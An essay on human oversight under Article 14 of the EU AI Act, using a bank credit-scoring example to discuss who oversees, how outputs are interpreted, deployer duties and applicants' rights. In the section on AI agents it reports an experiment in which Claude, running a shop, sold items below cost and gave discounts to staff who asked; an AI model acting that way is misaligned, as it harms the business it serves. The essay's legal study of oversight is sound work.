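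*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue for developers and auditors first published in German in July 2021, goes further. Under "autonomy and control", both users and affected persons should know how the system can be fully or partly shut down, and which committees and procedures decide on it. One reason for a shutdown is discrimination that cannot be fixed immediately. Affected persons should also have somewhere to complain, and the documentation should describe how far a complaint can lead to an enforceable shutdown or to changes in the system. Developers should record which groups they involved in deciding how to divide tasks between people and machine, and whether they obtained and considered those groups' opinions.

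Applied to the bank, this would give the refused applicant much more than a letter with reasons. She would know that the bank could switch the tool off, who decides that, and how to put her case to them, but she could not switch it off herself. Poretschkin and colleagues also want a plan that restricts activities such as correcting outputs to authorised persons. They use almost exactly the bank example to explain why different groups may need different information, because employees who directly supervise a system for credit checks should learn how it works in ways that may not be relevant to customers. So even the text that offers affected people the most keeps supervision with the staff. It is also a voluntary catalogue that predates the Act, and its requirements are not an interpretation of Article 14.

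In Gaube and colleagues' framework, affected people contribute mainly by providing information. A hospital compliance officer might order a model to be retrained because of patients' reports. Her ability to intervene depends on having the right information, and patients can supply some that no dashboard will show. A bank could similarly collect applicants' objections and send the analyst those that allege wrong data. Ten complaints about last year's salary figures would be good evidence of a fault, which the analyst could then trace.

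Complaints are a flawed way to monitor a tool. Only people who know about it and have the time and confidence to object will complain, and they may not be the people it harms most. Few will complain about a score that is wrong in their favour. Organised groups could do better. A consumer association that gathered several hundred refusals might notice a pattern that no single applicant could see, though it would lack the approvals to compare them with.

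Affected people might also enforce oversight from outside, through lawsuits that make its absence expensive. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) suggests that affected individuals and groups may be able to rely on the draft's oversight duties when they sue for damages in national courts. The same article mentions a leaked earlier draft that would have let overseers refuse to use a system without fearing "negative consequences", which is a protection for employees.

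A real objection to going beyond information and complaints is that affected people could be blamed when oversight fails. Corrêa and colleagues regard the appointed overseer as the weakest link, at risk of carrying a burden that organisations should bear. An affected person who formally shared in oversight would be in an even weaker position. A bank facing a discrimination claim could reply that the applicant had the explanation, knew about the complaint channel and raised no concerns. A right to be heard carries less of this risk, because the applicant loses nothing by leaving the checking to the bank.

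None of these proposals conflicts with Article 14(4), which doesn't forbid a provider or deployer from offering something to people who aren't assigned overseers. Article 14(3) may even accommodate the proposals, since a provider could identify a channel for applicants' objections as an oversight measure for the bank to operate. The officer who reads the objections would be exercising oversight with the applicants' help. But the current text of the article doesn't oblige a provider to include such a channel in every case, and the duty to detect anomalies can be met in other ways.

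A deployer could also appoint someone from an affected group as an overseer. A hospital might ask a former patient to join the committee that reviews its diagnostic system, train her, and give her a vote on suspending it. Article 26(2) doesn't list an employment contract among its conditions for overseers, although the hospital would need some arrangement that brought her within its organisation. She would then be a full overseer under Article 14(4). The provider would have to give her the same screens and explanations as the doctors on the committee, and she would use them mostly to review other people's results.

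## What interpreting an output correctly demands, and of whom

A former patient on a hospital's oversight committee would need to interpret the diagnostic system's results, as would the doctors on it. Article 14(4)(c) requires the provider to enable overseers "to correctly interpret" the output, but the Act doesn't define interpreting. *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* (Grady, 2022) criticised the Commission's draft of Article 13, which uses the same verb, for not defining it and for not setting out the technical measures by which a provider could show that its system complied. The final versions of the two articles don't define it either, so its meaning has to come from their context and from what people need to use an output well.

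### Understanding a system and interpreting its output

Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. A loan officer can acquire this general knowledge in training, before she sees any applicants. Point (c) concerns interpreting a particular output. An officer may understand that the bank's credit-scoring tool performs poorly for people with short credit histories, yet misinterpret a score because she fails to notice that the applicant's history is short.

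The word "correctly" in Article 14(4)(c) implies that some interpretations are wrong. Article 13(1), which doesn't use the word, requires providers to make systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer is often a company, so a person has to interpret the output on its behalf. In the bank, that person is the officer or the analyst, whoever is assigned oversight under Article 26. Article 13 mostly concerns the information the bank receives, while Article 14(4)(c) concerns what a person in the bank can do with it.

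The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain. The provider must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, including the accuracy metrics. "When appropriate", it must also describe the system's performance for particular groups and the input data the system needs. "Where applicable", it must describe the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, and include any other information deployers need to interpret that output.

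Article 13(1) also ties the "type and degree" of transparency to the obligations of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter, which include the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers. The right of some affected people to an explanation is in a later chapter, in Article 86. The test under Article 13 is therefore whether the bank has enough information to run the tool properly, and a tool could pass it even if a refused applicant could not understand the score.

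### A default risk of 0.18

Suppose the bank's tool gives an applicant a default risk of 0.18, and the bank normally refuses anyone above 0.15. (All the numbers here are invented.) The risk has a clear meaning only if the tool is well calibrated, which means that among people who receive a score of *p*, a share *p* really do default:

P(default | score = *p*) = *p*

If the bank lent to 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.18, about 180 would default and 820 would repay.

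The loan officer therefore needs to know that more than four in five people with this applicant's score of 0.18 would repay, so a refusal is not a prediction that she will default. The score also doesn't mean that the tool is 82% accurate, since accuracy describes how the tool performs across many cases.

The officer also needs to know where the cut-off comes from. Say the bank earns €300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €1,700 on one that she doesn't. Lending breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 300 = *p* × 1,700, which gives *p* = 0.15. On 1,000 loans at 0.18, the bank would earn €246,000 from the people who repay and lose €306,000 on the others, an average loss of €60 per loan. The applicant is therefore close enough to the cut-off that fairly modest evidence that the tool has overestimated her risk could justify lending to her, while an applicant at 0.60 would need much stronger evidence.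 If the tool displayed only the word "refuse", the officer couldn't tell the two apart. The Act's definition of an AI system counts both predictions and recommendations as outputs, so a provider may choose to supply either, but a bare recommendation is much harder to interpret.

The analyst's job is to check whether about 18% of loans scored 0.18 default. The number of defaults will vary by chance. With 1,000 independent loans at this risk, the expected number is 180 and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.18 × 0.82), or about 12, so 190 defaults would be unremarkable and 250 would be a warning. Defaults aren't fully independent, because a recession causes many borrowers to default at once, so the analyst would also have to ask whether the tool or the economy had changed.

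A more awkward problem is that the bank refuses most people who score 0.18, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. She can count defaults only among the people it accepted, nearly all of whom scored below 0.15. The few whom officers accepted against the score are not a random sample. Above the cut-off she depends heavily on the provider's own tests, so she needs the accuracy figures in the instructions for use to interpret those scores.

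Even good calibration can mislead. The 1,000 applicants might divide like this:

| Group | Applicants scored 0.18 | Would default | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 160 | 0.20 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 0.18 |

The tool's scores are exactly right on average but much too high for self-employed applicants, who would fall comfortably below the cut-off if their scores matched their true risk. An officer who knows that 0.18 means "180 in 1,000" will still overestimate a self-employed applicant's risk. She cannot discover the problem from one file, so she needs either the provider to report performance for that group or the analyst to find the pattern and warn her.

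Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong. One precondition is the ability to detect the relevant cues, which poor training, attention or motivation can impair. In this example, the officer could be well trained and attentive and still miss the cue, because it exists only in the combined figures.

The applicant needs much less. She would want to know whether the tool used the right salary and what she could change before applying again. Knowing that most people with her score repay might help her argue with the bank. But she does not need the standard deviation, and the bank owes her any explanation under other provisions, such as Article 86. Article 14(4)(c) concerns the people who will act on the 0.18 for the bank.

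### Whether the Act requires explainable AI

None of the bank's calculations used XAI. Calibration figures can show what a score means without showing why one applicant received it. Researchers who have written about XAI and the Act disagree mainly about whether Article 14(4)(c) also requires that explanation.

During the debate on the proposal, some people thought providers would have to replace black-box models with transparent ones, while others thought XAI techniques might help with compliance. In *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argued that the proposal neither mandated XAI nor banned black-box systems. They described XAI as an intensely researched field with technical limitations. In their view, the legislation pursues its aims through human oversight and transparency, which includes documentation. They illustrated this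 with AI-based proctoring software, which supervises students during exams.

Exam proctoring is an example that supports their position. If a proctoring tool flags a student for looking away from the screen, a teacher could interpret the flag by replaying the recording and seeing that he had dropped his pen. She would need to know how often the flags are false alarms, but not how the model works internally.

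Other researchers have found a stronger requirement in the same provision. Gyevnar and colleagues took "interpretation tools and methods" in the 2021 draft to include XAI, and concluded that the draft seemed to require explanations produced after a decision. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) argues more cautiously, distinguishing global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, from local explanations, which cover one result. The draft's rules on documentation and user instructions covered global explanations. The draft never mentioned local explanations, but understanding a particular output generally requires one, so Article 14(4)(c) might require them indirectly.

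In a more recent paper, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) go further. They write that new legislation, especially in the EU, implicitly requires XAI because it requires companies to disclose how black-box models reach their results. They divide the Act's explanation duties into three layers: technical documentation, instructions for use and oversight under Articles 13 and 14, and explanations to affected people under Article 86. These layers are based partly on audience, which counts against the idea that one explanation must serve everybody. In their view, a legal explanation should give its intended audience enough information to understand, but need not suit each individual. A bank could therefore write its explanations for the average trained loan officer.

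The final wording favours Panigutti and colleagues. Under the draft, overseers were to take account "in particular" of the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools. The text now in force, as the European Commission publishes it, says "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". An example is hard to read as a requirement. The word "available" also points to tools that already exist, not ones the provider must invent. And Article 13 asks for a description of the system's capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable", which would be an odd qualification if every high-risk system had to have them.

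That doesn't refute the indirect argument, though, because an example can be optional in general and still be the only thing that works in a given case. If the bank used a simple scorecard, which adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, the officer could see from the points why an applicant scored badly. With an opaque model, she would know that 18 in 100 such applicants default, but she might not know whether the score rests mainly on a debt the applicant has since paid off.

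The disagreement therefore depends on how much "interpret" includes. If it means knowing what the output implies about the world, calibration data and a clear screen may be enough. If it includes knowing why this case produced this output, an officer using an opaque model will usually need a local explanation. Point (d) of Article 14(4), the ability to override the output "in any particular situation", somewhat supports the broader meaning, because an officer needs grounds for treating one applicant differently from the rest. Sovrano and colleagues connected the two points in their 2021 survey, calling this kind of explainability "user-empowering", in contrast to the "compliance-oriented" kind that helps to check whether a system meets the law. But the officer's grounds can also come from the applicant's file or a phone call. XAI is one means of meeting Article 14(4)(c), and for some opaque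 systems probably the only practical one. European standards bodies are still writing the standards that may settle what a provider must supply.

### Explanations that people misread

Adding an explanation doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation, because people misread explanations too. SHAP, one of the most popular XAI methods, splits a prediction into a contribution from each input, starting from the average prediction. For the bank's applicant, it might produce:

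0.18 = 0.08 (average) + 0.06 (short time in job) + 0.05 (existing debts) − 0.01 (savings)

Each contribution can depend on all the inputs, so if the applicant had been in her job for longer, the contribution from her debts might also have been different. A loan officer would naturally conclude that the longer time in the job would lower her risk by up to 0.06 and bring her under the cut-off, but that may be false.

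Günther and colleagues show this with heart disease data. In one example, SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, which suggests that a given patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. But when they increase his age and hold everything else fixed, the prediction falls. The SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age, which the age plot doesn't show. Reading the plot this way is exactly right only if the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of each input. They consider it unrealistic to expect this of a real model, though it may be roughly true among similar patients.

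The band on Günther and colleagues' explanation card for doctors tests for this problem. Its edges are the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the provider varies the age of each similar patient. If they are far apart, the doctor can't read the plot in the natural way. The provider, which has access to the model, has to run this test, and this fits Article 14(4)(c) well because the provider must enable correct interpretation. The card is still a proposal, and Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to find out whether such cards reduce misreading.

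Applicants can misread explanations just as easily. In another of their examples, a bank refuses a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year for two years. By then she has the $14,000, but she is also 34 and earns more, and with a complex model those changes could lead to another refusal. The advice was correct when the bank gave it, but she would also need to know how far her circumstances could change before it stopped being true.

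Such results make it hard to certify an XAI method as sufficient on its own. In their 2026 paper, Sovrano and colleagues score ten common methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. SHAP gets 5 for including the inputs that influenced the output, 5 for leaving out those that didn't, and 4 for stability. LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler one around a single case, gets 2, 2 and 1. These scores are the researchers' judgements from the literature, made after starting with ChatGPT's estimates and changing all of them. The researchers warn that the resulting compliance scores do not prove legal compliance. SHAP's high marks are for how well its numbers reflect the model. They don't show whether a loan officer will draw the right conclusion from those numbers, which is what Article 14(4)(c) concerns.

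### When a correct reading does not settle the question

Some outputs remain open to dispute even when everyone has read them correctly. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool that selected four of ten men and three of ten women, taken from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). An overseer who calculates that the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's threshold of 80%, has interpreted the figures correctly but hasn't yet shown that the tool is unfair.

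One reason is the size of the sample. If the employer had picked seven people at random from ten men and ten women, three or fewer of them would have been women exactly half the time, and each of those results would miss the 80% threshold. Selecting one more woman and one fewer man would have put the women ahead. If the tool had selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. An overseer who doesn't know how many people the ratio is based on can learn little from it.

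The other reason is that fairness is not purely statistical. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the overseer, or her supervisor, will often have discretion to decide whether the number reflects unfairness, and the employer may conclude that the process was fair. The overseer isn't bound by the provider's threshold either. Her task under Article 14 includes protecting fundamental rights, so she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. The provider, employer, legislator and court may each have a different idea of the right answer.

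Interpreting an output "correctly" under Article 14(4)(c) can't mean reaching the right verdict on fairness, because the provider doesn't know that verdict and so couldn't enable the overseer to reach it. The provider can make sure that she sees the two rates, the number of candidates and the source of the 80% rule. It should also make clear that it chose the threshold itself and that a tool can stay above the threshold and still break the law. She then decides what to do about a ratio of 75%, and point (d) gives her the power to act on her decision.

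### Clinicians, patients and "natural persons"

In an intensive-care unit, the doctor and the patient are both natural persons. A table of roles under the Act could correctly list clinicians and patients together under that label, with the hospital as deployer and the software company as provider. But a designer who used the table to apply Article 14 might mistake "natural person", a legal term for a human being, for the name of a role, and conclude that the patient must also be able to interpret the output.

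The mistake of expecting the affected person to oversee the model is easy to see in intensive care, where the patient may be unconscious. If a model predicts that her condition will soon worsen, a nurse or doctor has to read the prediction, check it against her pulse and blood pressure, and decide what to do. The patient or her family may later want an explanation of her treatment, but that wouldn't help anyone oversee the model at the bedside. The same mistake looks more reasonable with a loan applicant, who can read a letter from the bank.

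Clinicians add to the confusion because several labels fit them at once. The doctor in intensive care is an end user, meaning a professional who works with the output, and she is also an overseer if the hospital has assigned her oversight. Günther and colleagues note that a doctor using a model to predict heart disease could be a deployer as well. That would be true if she runs her own practice and chose the tool herself, but in a hospital, the deployer will normally be the hospital.

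Research on what clinicians need from an explanation can be good evidence about Article 14(4)(c), even if the researchers write only about "end users", because hospitals give clinicians the job of checking the output and the authority to disregard it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses a more precise term, "human oversight personnel", for the people who must be able to interpret outputs correctly. A developer who tests a display on the doctors and nurses assigned to check the output is testing it on both end users and overseers. Testing it on patients might help improve the hospital's leaflets, but the results would be poor evidence that the system meets Article 14.

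## Whether the overseer is the person who decides or a separate monitor

When the bank, as deployer, appoints overseers, its two obvious candidates are the loan officer, who makes the decisions, and the analyst, who only monitors. The choice also affects the software company, because an officer needs a screen that explains one score and an analyst needs figures on thousands of them.

### Making a decision and correcting it

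Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the 2019 guidelines' distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop by asking what would happen without that person. If the process could not produce a decision without her, she is in the loop, and her involvement is "constitutive". They compare her to a gate. If the process would produce decisions anyway but she can prevent, change or override them, she is on the loop, more like a switch, and her involvement is "corrective".

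If the bank's tool drafts a refusal and waits for the officer to approve it, she is in the loop. If the tool sends the refusal after an hour unless she objects, she is on the loop, even though she may read the same file and reach the same view. When her signature is required, she is in the loop, however routine signing has become.

Baum and Laux argue that human oversight always means a corrective role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and is in a position to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. Taking part in every decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an overseer. For example, an officer who clicks "approve" on every file without thinking is not overseeing the system.

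Baum and Laux credit an early version of the distinction to Laux's earlier work, which defined overseers more broadly. It counted doctors and judges who decide with the help of an AI system as first-degree overseers, and auditors who can only correct a decision afterwards as second-degree overseers. The loan officer and the analyst would both have qualified as overseers. On the 2026 account, the officer's lending decision is not oversight, and she is an overseer only if her job also includes checking the tool.

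Baum and Laux apply their account to Article 14 but do not set out to interpret the Act's terms. Whether the law excludes the officer therefore depends on how well their account fits the text.

### The two roles in the text of Article 14

Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias, applies particularly to systems that support "decisions to be taken by natural persons". The bank's tool is one of these, and the officer is the person most likely to rely on it too much, so the natural reading is that she is an overseer. But the provision doesn't state that overseers must take the decisions themselves, or that the bias must be their own, so it could also cover the analyst. If the analyst noticed that officers had followed the score in 990 of 1,000 cases, including 40 where the file showed an obvious mistake, she too would be aware of automation bias.

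Point (d), the ability to set aside the output "in any particular situation", is harder for a monitor to satisfy. An analyst who studies the figures at the end of the month cannot set aside the output for an applicant the bank refused earlier that month, unless the bank lets her reopen the case. The provision's verb "reverse" suits a later reviewer, but "disregard" makes sense only for someone who would otherwise have taken the output into account when making a decision.

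*Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle article by Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners, examines how early the overseer must be able to act. He imagines a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and automatically removes any it catches cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so nobody can properly undo the decision. He argues that point (d) requires the overseer to learn of each removal before it happens and have time to examine it. Where people can reverse the output, he thinks it may be enough to review selected cases afterwards, such as those challenged by the people concerned, preferably with some spot checks. Most loan refusals belong in this group because a bank can reopen a file, although that may not help an applicant who has meanwhile lost the house she was buying. For point (e), the power to intervene or stop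 the system, he thinks even high-level supervision might be enough, which would suit the analyst.

Wojdyło describes the exam overseer as on the loop. By Baum and Laux's test, she is on the loop only if the removal goes ahead unless she objects. If the system waits for her confirmation, she is in the loop, even though she is doing what point (d) seems to require.

Article 14(5) is the most difficult provision for Baum and Laux. It requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. Recital 73 calls this an "enhanced human oversight requirement", but on Baum and Laux's account, having to approve a decision cannot by itself be oversight.

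They could reply that their definitions depend on which process one has in mind. They describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Similarly, a camera system produces matches by itself, and the two verifiers stand outside that process and can reject its results. The verifiers are also part of a longer process that may end in an arrest. At the bank, the tool produces its score without the officer, who can disregard it, but the bank makes no loan without her.

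Article 14(4) is about the output of the AI system, which in the bank is the score. The officer's role is to correct the score, while her decision is part of what makes the loan. This reply removes most of the conflict between the theory and the Act, but it also removes most of the reason for excluding her as an overseer. The bank still can't show that she oversees the tool merely by producing her signature on every file.

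### One person in both roles

Baum and Laux accept that one person may both decide and oversee, and that sometimes nobody else could plausibly oversee. They see this as a design problem, because someone who has to act for the process to work may lose the critical distance needed to check it. For example, an officer with forty files to finish by the evening has a reason not to look for faults in the tool that lets her finish them.

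One remedy is to have different people check individual decisions, overall patterns and legal compliance. In the bank, these could be the officer, the analyst and a compliance department. Another remedy is to design the tool to reveal disagreement, for example by showing the officer where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

The two roles also catch different faults, so a bank that appointed only one of them would have a gap in its oversight. Suppose 3,000 people apply each month, and on the first of the month a data supplier starts sending last year's salaries. An attentive officer might spot a wrong salary that morning but take it for an isolated error. The analyst would probably recognise a general fault, but with a monthly review she might not see it until the tool had scored all 3,000 applicants.

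A separate position doesn't guarantee an independent view, either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. She can override its priorities and adjust its alarms, but after long use, the sense of which patients are in danger that she relies on to correct it comes partly from its own predictions. An analyst who had learned from the tool to recognize risky borrowers would have the same difficulty.

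### Whether the deployer must appoint anyone

On a literal reading of Article 26, the bank might not need an overseer at all. Wojdyło sets out this reading before rejecting it. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which might omit oversight if the provider was careless. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to qualified people, which could mean only that any oversight must go to such people. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. No sentence in the Act plainly obliges deployers to ensure human oversight while they use the system. The drafting history gives this reading some support, since the negotiators dropped Parliament's version, which did contain such a duty.

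Wojdyło argues against this reading mostly from context. Recital 66 describes the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, as necessary to reduce risks effectively, and under recital 73, people should oversee these systems throughout their lifecycle. Leaving oversight to the deployer's discretion is incompatible with both aims. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, so a deployer that must follow the instructions must also carry out the measures. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they implement human oversight, which would be strange if they could choose to have none.

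The argument from Article 27 covers the bank, but it is weaker for a private employer using a recruitment tool, because Article 27 generally doesn't apply to such employers. A better argument is that Article 26(2) says deployers "shall assign" oversight. If a rule required a school to assign supervision of its swimming pool to a qualified lifeguard, few people would think the school could open the pool without one.

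The duty to appoint an overseer may still require little of deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that providers must design for oversight and specify measures, but deployers need not put those measures into practice. It argues that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight arrangements, and that the separate monitoring duty in Article 26(5) requires deployers only to observe the system passively and suspend it if risks arise. The only explicit oversight duty it finds for deployers is to use competent people.

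This probably understates Article 26(1), which requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that use follows the instructions. If the software company's manual calls for a second look at every score near the cut-off, the bank would have trouble justifying a failure to arrange one. But the criticism holds where the manual is vague, because a bank could then appoint one qualified analyst, give her little to do, and argue that it had complied.

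### What the Commission's draft guidelines say

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of Annex III, because it doesn't change the system's intended purpose. The draft presents human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it can't exempt a system from that status.

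Human involvement matters only in that it can help a provider show that a system qualifies for an exemption, for instance because the system just improves work that a person has already completed. A tool that corrected the grammar in an officer's finished report might qualify. But a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

The draft therefore keeps tools that only advise a human decision-maker within reach of Article 14. With many of these tools, the decision-maker is the only person who sees each case in time to disregard the output, which is a practical reason to count her as an overseer. The draft is limited to classification and doesn't address whether she counts as one. That question may have to wait for the Commission's guidelines on the requirements themselves. The final classification guidelines do not seem to have been published.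 Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a law-firm article from 12 November, still relies on the draft.

### When the system is an AI agent

AI agents pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision. This makes it harder for the overseer to be the person who decides, because there may be no single output to accept or reject. Gardhouse and colleagues open with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found popular products and restocked them, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to staff who asked. The shop lost money through many small actions, not one bad recommendation that a manager could have overruled. Newer agents are far more capable, but they also take more actions that nobody checks.

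Suppose the bank replaced its scoring tool with an agent that collected payslips, queried a credit register, set a limit and sent the customer an offer overnight. The Commission's draft would treat these linked steps as one system, and the provider could not exempt the payslip module separately if the system as a whole influenced key aspects of the lending decision. Article 14 would then cover the whole agent, although the loan officer would no longer decide anything.

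Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14(4) can work here. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one once a customer has accepted an offer and spent the money. The provision also relies on overseers being able to follow the system's actions in real time, which is difficult when several agents interact at high speed.

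Baum and Laux suggest that people can play a corrective role by setting limits in advance, as well as by watching a system live or reviewing it later. A driver is too slow to correct a car's emergency braking, but someone can adjust how sensitive the brakes are. Similarly, the bank could forbid the agent to lend more than €5,000. Whoever sets this limit must also return to see how the agent behaves and revise the limit, because Baum and Laux regard a limit that nobody can revisit as merely part of the system's design.

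Limits set in advance do not easily satisfy point (d), because it covers "any particular situation", including those that nobody foresaw. The bank might therefore still have to make the agent wait for a person's approval on refusals and large loans. The loan officer would then be involved again, but in fewer cases.

### Contractors, provider staff and recruiters

The overseer need not be the deployer's employee. The Act's article on AI literacy likewise covers "other persons" who deal with AI systems on an organisation's behalf. McClune (2026) reports in *AI's human in the loop means you* that companies have been rehiring former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them, though her opinion article doesn't show how common this is. A former loan officer could have the competence that Article 26(2) requires, but the bank would also have to give her authority over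 the tool, which a contractor who only writes reports would lack.

Outsourcing can also change who the deployer is. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules treat whoever is responsible for deciding to use a system, and how to use it, as the deployer, even without technical control. A bank that hires a monitoring firm but still decides how its officers use the tool remains the deployer. If the bank hands all its small loans to a broker who chooses her own tool, the broker is probably the deployer and has to appoint the overseers.

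An engineer at the software company is a less natural choice. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system to the deployer in a way that enables overseers to do their work, which suggests that they are on the deployer's side. The article does not forbid the bank from authorising the engineer to pause the tool, and she might recognise a malfunction sooner than anyone else. But she would be judging her own employer's product and could not decide individual loans. The provider has a separate duty to monitor its systems after sale, and she can help with that without being an overseer under Article 14.

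The same uncertainty appears in the tools that companies use to check compliance. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools. One question is who is responsible for human oversight, "developer, recruiter, or another designated role". The provider needs to know who will oversee the system, but the deployer chooses that person.

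Elsewhere Punzi and colleagues mostly assume that the overseer is the recruiter, who should understand a candidate's matching score well enough to detect errors and perhaps override it. The developer is a more plausible overseer in their setting than in most, because they imagine a bank that builds the tool for its own human resources department. The bank would then normally be both provider and deployer, and the developer would be its employee. The bank could appoint her to watch for malfunctions, as the lending analyst does, and leave individual candidates to the recruiter.

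The checklist also asks what happens if several people oversee the same case and disagree. Article 14 has no general rule for this.

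## What affected people receive under other provisions

The refused applicant has no part in oversight, however the bank divides it between the officer and the analyst. Her rights come from other articles of the Act and from the GDPR, and she holds most of them against the bank, which knows who she is, rather than against the software company.

| Provision | Who owes it | What the applicant gets | When | Main limits |
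|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | The bank, as deployer | Notice that the bank uses a high-risk system on her | No deadline in the text | Annex III systems only; separate rules for law enforcement |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank, as deployer | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision, if she asks | Annex III systems except critical infrastructure; significant decisions; exceptions in EU or national law |
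| AI Act, Article 85 | The market surveillance authority | Consideration of her complaint | Whenever she has grounds to suspect a breach | No right to a particular outcome |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The bank, as controller of her data | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Normally within a month of her request | The bank may raise trade secrets |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The bank, as controller | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and to contest the decision | After an automated decision | Decisions based on a contract or her consent |

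### Notice and explanation under the Act

Under Recital 93, the notice should mention the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation, so a paragraph on the application form would probably be enough. Article 26(11) covers systems that only "assist in making decisions", so the bank must give notice even if an officer decides every case. Employers have a stricter duty under Article 26(7), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act. They must inform affected workers and their representatives before using any high-risk system at the workplace, including Annex I systems.

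When the bank refuses the loan, the applicant has a right to an explanation under Article 86 if the refusal has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and if she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so she should meet the first condition. The bank must then explain the part the tool played and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to explain fully how the tool produced 0.18.

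The 2026 amendments postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 6, 14 and 26, but not the chapter that contains Articles 85 and 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Formally, the applicant already has a right to an explanation. But Article 6 classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 the bank can argue that no system yet fits the description in Article 86.

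The exemption for tools first sold before December 2027 could limit the applicant's rights for much longer. Article 111(2) grants it to "operators", which include deployers, so read literally, it exempts both the bank and the software company from the Act's high-risk rules. The bank might then owe her neither notice nor an explanation under the Act, and she would have to rely on other laws.

### When a score counts as a decision

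Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention. The Article 15 right to information about the logic involved is also tied to such decisions. The bank can therefore argue that neither right applies because a loan officer made the decision.

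SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a negative assessment of a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the assessment. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice weakened that defence in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023.

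The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency, which did know, wouldn't have to explain it.

The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas the bank runs its own tool. The reasoning still suggests that the bank's refusals should be treated as automated if its officers merely follow the score. In the German case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the bank's officers follow the tool in 990 of 1,000 cases, the applicant has a good starting point but not conclusive evidence, because officers who considered every file carefully might still agree with a good tool.

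Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as demanding a human in the loop. After *SCHUFA*, that person's signature may not be enough to keep a decision outside Article 22. Human intervention under Article 22(3), by contrast, comes after an automated decision and can change it, so in Baum and Laux's terms it is corrective, like oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. The same bank officer could do both jobs, but under Article 22(3) the applicant can require the bank to have someone review her case.

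Under the ruling, an applicant's claim under Article 22 of the GDPR weakens as the officer judges each file more independently, because the decision is no longer automated. Article 86 of the Act fills much of this gap, since it requires only that the bank decided "on the basis of" the tool's output. An applicant could still demand an explanation if the officer considered the score carefully and then refused her.

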